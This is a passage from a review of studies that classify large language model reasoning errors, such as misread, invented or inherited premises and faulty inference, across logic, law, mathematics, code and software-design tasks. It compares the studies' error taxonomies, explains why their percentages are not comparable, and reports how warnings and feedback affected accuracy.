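A model can also fail when it has every premise it needs. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied such failures using a psychological theory of reasoning. According to the theory, people treat a statement of alternatives as a question and new information as its answer, which can make them discard an alternative too early.

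In one example, the first premise is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second premise is that Sally has a king. In earlier research, 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace. This does not follow, because Sally could also have a king in the second case.

Richardson and colleagues used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct, and individual models ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%. Models with higher scores in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted fallacies (rank correlation 0.36).

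Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. Premise order does not affect what follows logically, so these models must have combined correct information badly. The researchers chose problems that tend to produce fallacies, so the results do not show how often models make such errors in ordinary reasoning.

If a model continues from the false conclusion "Mary has an ace", that conclusion becomes a wrong derived premise. Some researchers might also call the original error a misreading, because the model treated "either A or B" as just A. If the model restates the first premise incorrectly before drawing the conclusion, that can confirm the misreading.

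Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of error more clearly in *LogicGraph*. They asked models to find as many proofs as possible for each of 900 logic problems. A solver checked whether each step followed from the premises it cited, and whether the final conclusion followed from the problem's own premises. A faulty proof could then be labeled as misunderstanding the problem, using bad logic, or both. Models often invented an intermediate statement to reach the conclusion they had been asked to prove.

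### How the schemes map onto sources and faults

In software design, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) studied how models turn written requirements into diagrams of a program's parts (*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*). They distinguish errors in reading the requirements, errors within the reasoning, and errors in turning the plan into diagram code.

The table compares this scheme with those above and with the grid-puzzle codes of Tyagi and colleagues. A dash means a scheme has no label for the category. Some labels appear more than once because they combine several sources or faults.

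| Source and fault | Grid puzzles | Law | AIME 2026 | Code | Logic | Software design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed, misread | 1 | misinterpretation, factual hallucination | misread or altered condition | misread input | semantic misinterpretation | unsupported relation |
| Borrowed, invented | 1 | factual hallucination | fabricated condition | – | fact hallucination | unsupported entity, over-specific detail |
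| Borrowed, left out | 2 | misinterpretation | omitted constraint | skipped statements | information omission | missed requirement |
| Derived, inherited error | 4 | conclusion from false premises (final step only) | long reasoning on a false premise | – | – | – |
| Derived, miscopied or misused | – | – | misused value | misreported output | – | contradiction, dropped step |
| Recalled, false | – | factual hallucination | false mathematical claim | built-in functions | fact hallucination | tool misuse |
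| Recalled, true but does not apply | – | – | technique with unmet conditions | – | fact hallucination | tool misuse |
| Assumed, unsupported | 3, 6 | misinterpretation | unproven assumption | lack of verification | fact hallucination | speculative branch |
| Right premises, bad inference | a, c | conclusion from incomplete premises (final step only) | faulty inference, miscalculation | computation, indexing, control flow | invalid deduction, misapplied rule | – |

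The fallacy study covers only the last row. An irrelevant premise in law does not fit in the table, because it can be true and can come from any source.

Inherited errors, in which a step takes its premise from an earlier mistake, have the fewest usable labels. The schemes for code, logic and software design have no label for them, and the legal scheme records them only in the final answer. The AIME label includes them but doesn't show where they came from. Only the grid-puzzle scheme has a label that identifies these steps, whatever their length or position.

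### Why the percentages are not comparable

Misinterpretation makes up 88% of the hand-labelled premise faults in law, while problem interpretation makes up 3.3% of the AIME faults. The two shares count different faults, so the gap does not show that models read mathematics problems far more accurately than legal ones. The legal figure includes misapplied rules and excludes errors in the final step. The AIME total includes calculation errors, bad proofs and unfinished solutions.

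Error rates also depend on step size. GPT-4o flagged an average of 22% to 51% of the premises in a legal chain, depending on the model, and these chains averaged fewer than five premises. The AIME panel flagged only 2.9% of the steps in Nemotron's traces, which averaged 154 steps, but 45.7% of the traces had at least one fault more serious than "neutral".

Whether a premise counts as an error also depends on which facts the task permits. LogicGraph treats any premise from outside the problem as a hallucination, even if it is true, whereas competition mathematics requires outside facts. Rahmanian and colleagues count including a patient's date of birth as an error if the requirements mention only "new patient information", although a working medical system would probably need it.

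Percentages can mislead even when the tasks and categories are the same. Rahmanian and colleagues examined 60 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all for the same 20 exercises. Errors in reading the requirements made up 30.9% of R1's errors and 56.7% of V4-Pro's, but their number per trace rose only from about 2.2 to 3.0. Most of the increase in their share came from a drop in errors in turning the plan into code, from about 3.4 per trace to 0.3.

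The choice of traces can also hide errors. Abdollahi and colleagues examined only failures, so they could not find wrong premises in traces with the right output. Examining only failures among the AIME traces would miss about 45% of the faults.

### Patterns that hold across fields

The most common fault often depends on the task. Misinterpretation was the most common premise fault for all four models in the hand-labelled legal chains, and computation was the most common failure for all four models in the code study. These comparisons are fairly reliable because each uses the same tasks and labels for every model. The model also matters, as the two DeepSeek models in the software-design study show.

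When the problem supplies the facts, models often misuse them more than they invent new ones. The students found 115 misinterpretations and eight factual hallucinations in the legal chains. Hallucination was also the smallest category in the code study. In the AIME traces, the panel found 36 misread or altered conditions and 14 fabricated ones. Graph colouring was an exception for some models, which invented edges much more often than they seemed to forget them. Invented premises are also common in software design, because adding detail is part of the task.

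Right answers with faulty reasoning appear in both law and mathematics. In the hand-labelled legal chains, nine of the 48 right answers came from reasoning with false premises. How often this happens is less certain, because the larger counts depend on automatic judges that raise false alarms.

General warnings about typical errors have small and uneven effects. In the civil procedure study, researchers added descriptions of common errors to four kinds of prompt.

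| Prompt | Llama, no warning | Llama, warning | Gemini 1.5 Flash, no warning | Gemini 1.5 Flash, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 53.71% | 57.14% | 63.31% | 64.50% |
| Plan, then solve | 50.29% | 52.00% | 59.17% | 62.13% |
| Self-correct | 48.58% | 52.57% | 61.54% | 59.76% |
| Choose a strategy | 47.42% | 49.14% | 64.50% | 63.31% |

The largest gain was about four percentage points, or seven of 175 questions, and Gemini did worse with two of the prompts. Similar warnings had no clear benefit on grid puzzles. In software design, a prompt based on the error categories improved the average diagram score by 4.0 points across three models. However, Rahmanian and colleagues compared it with a one-sentence prompt, so any detailed instructions might have helped.

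Specific feedback looks more promising, and it can help a model more when it describes the error and its severity as well as its location. In *Reasoning Jury*, Nemotron retried the 877 attempts in which the panel had found a fault more serious than "neutral". It answered 71.2% correctly when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. The experiment did not include a retry without feedback, so the benefit of knowing the location alone is unclear.
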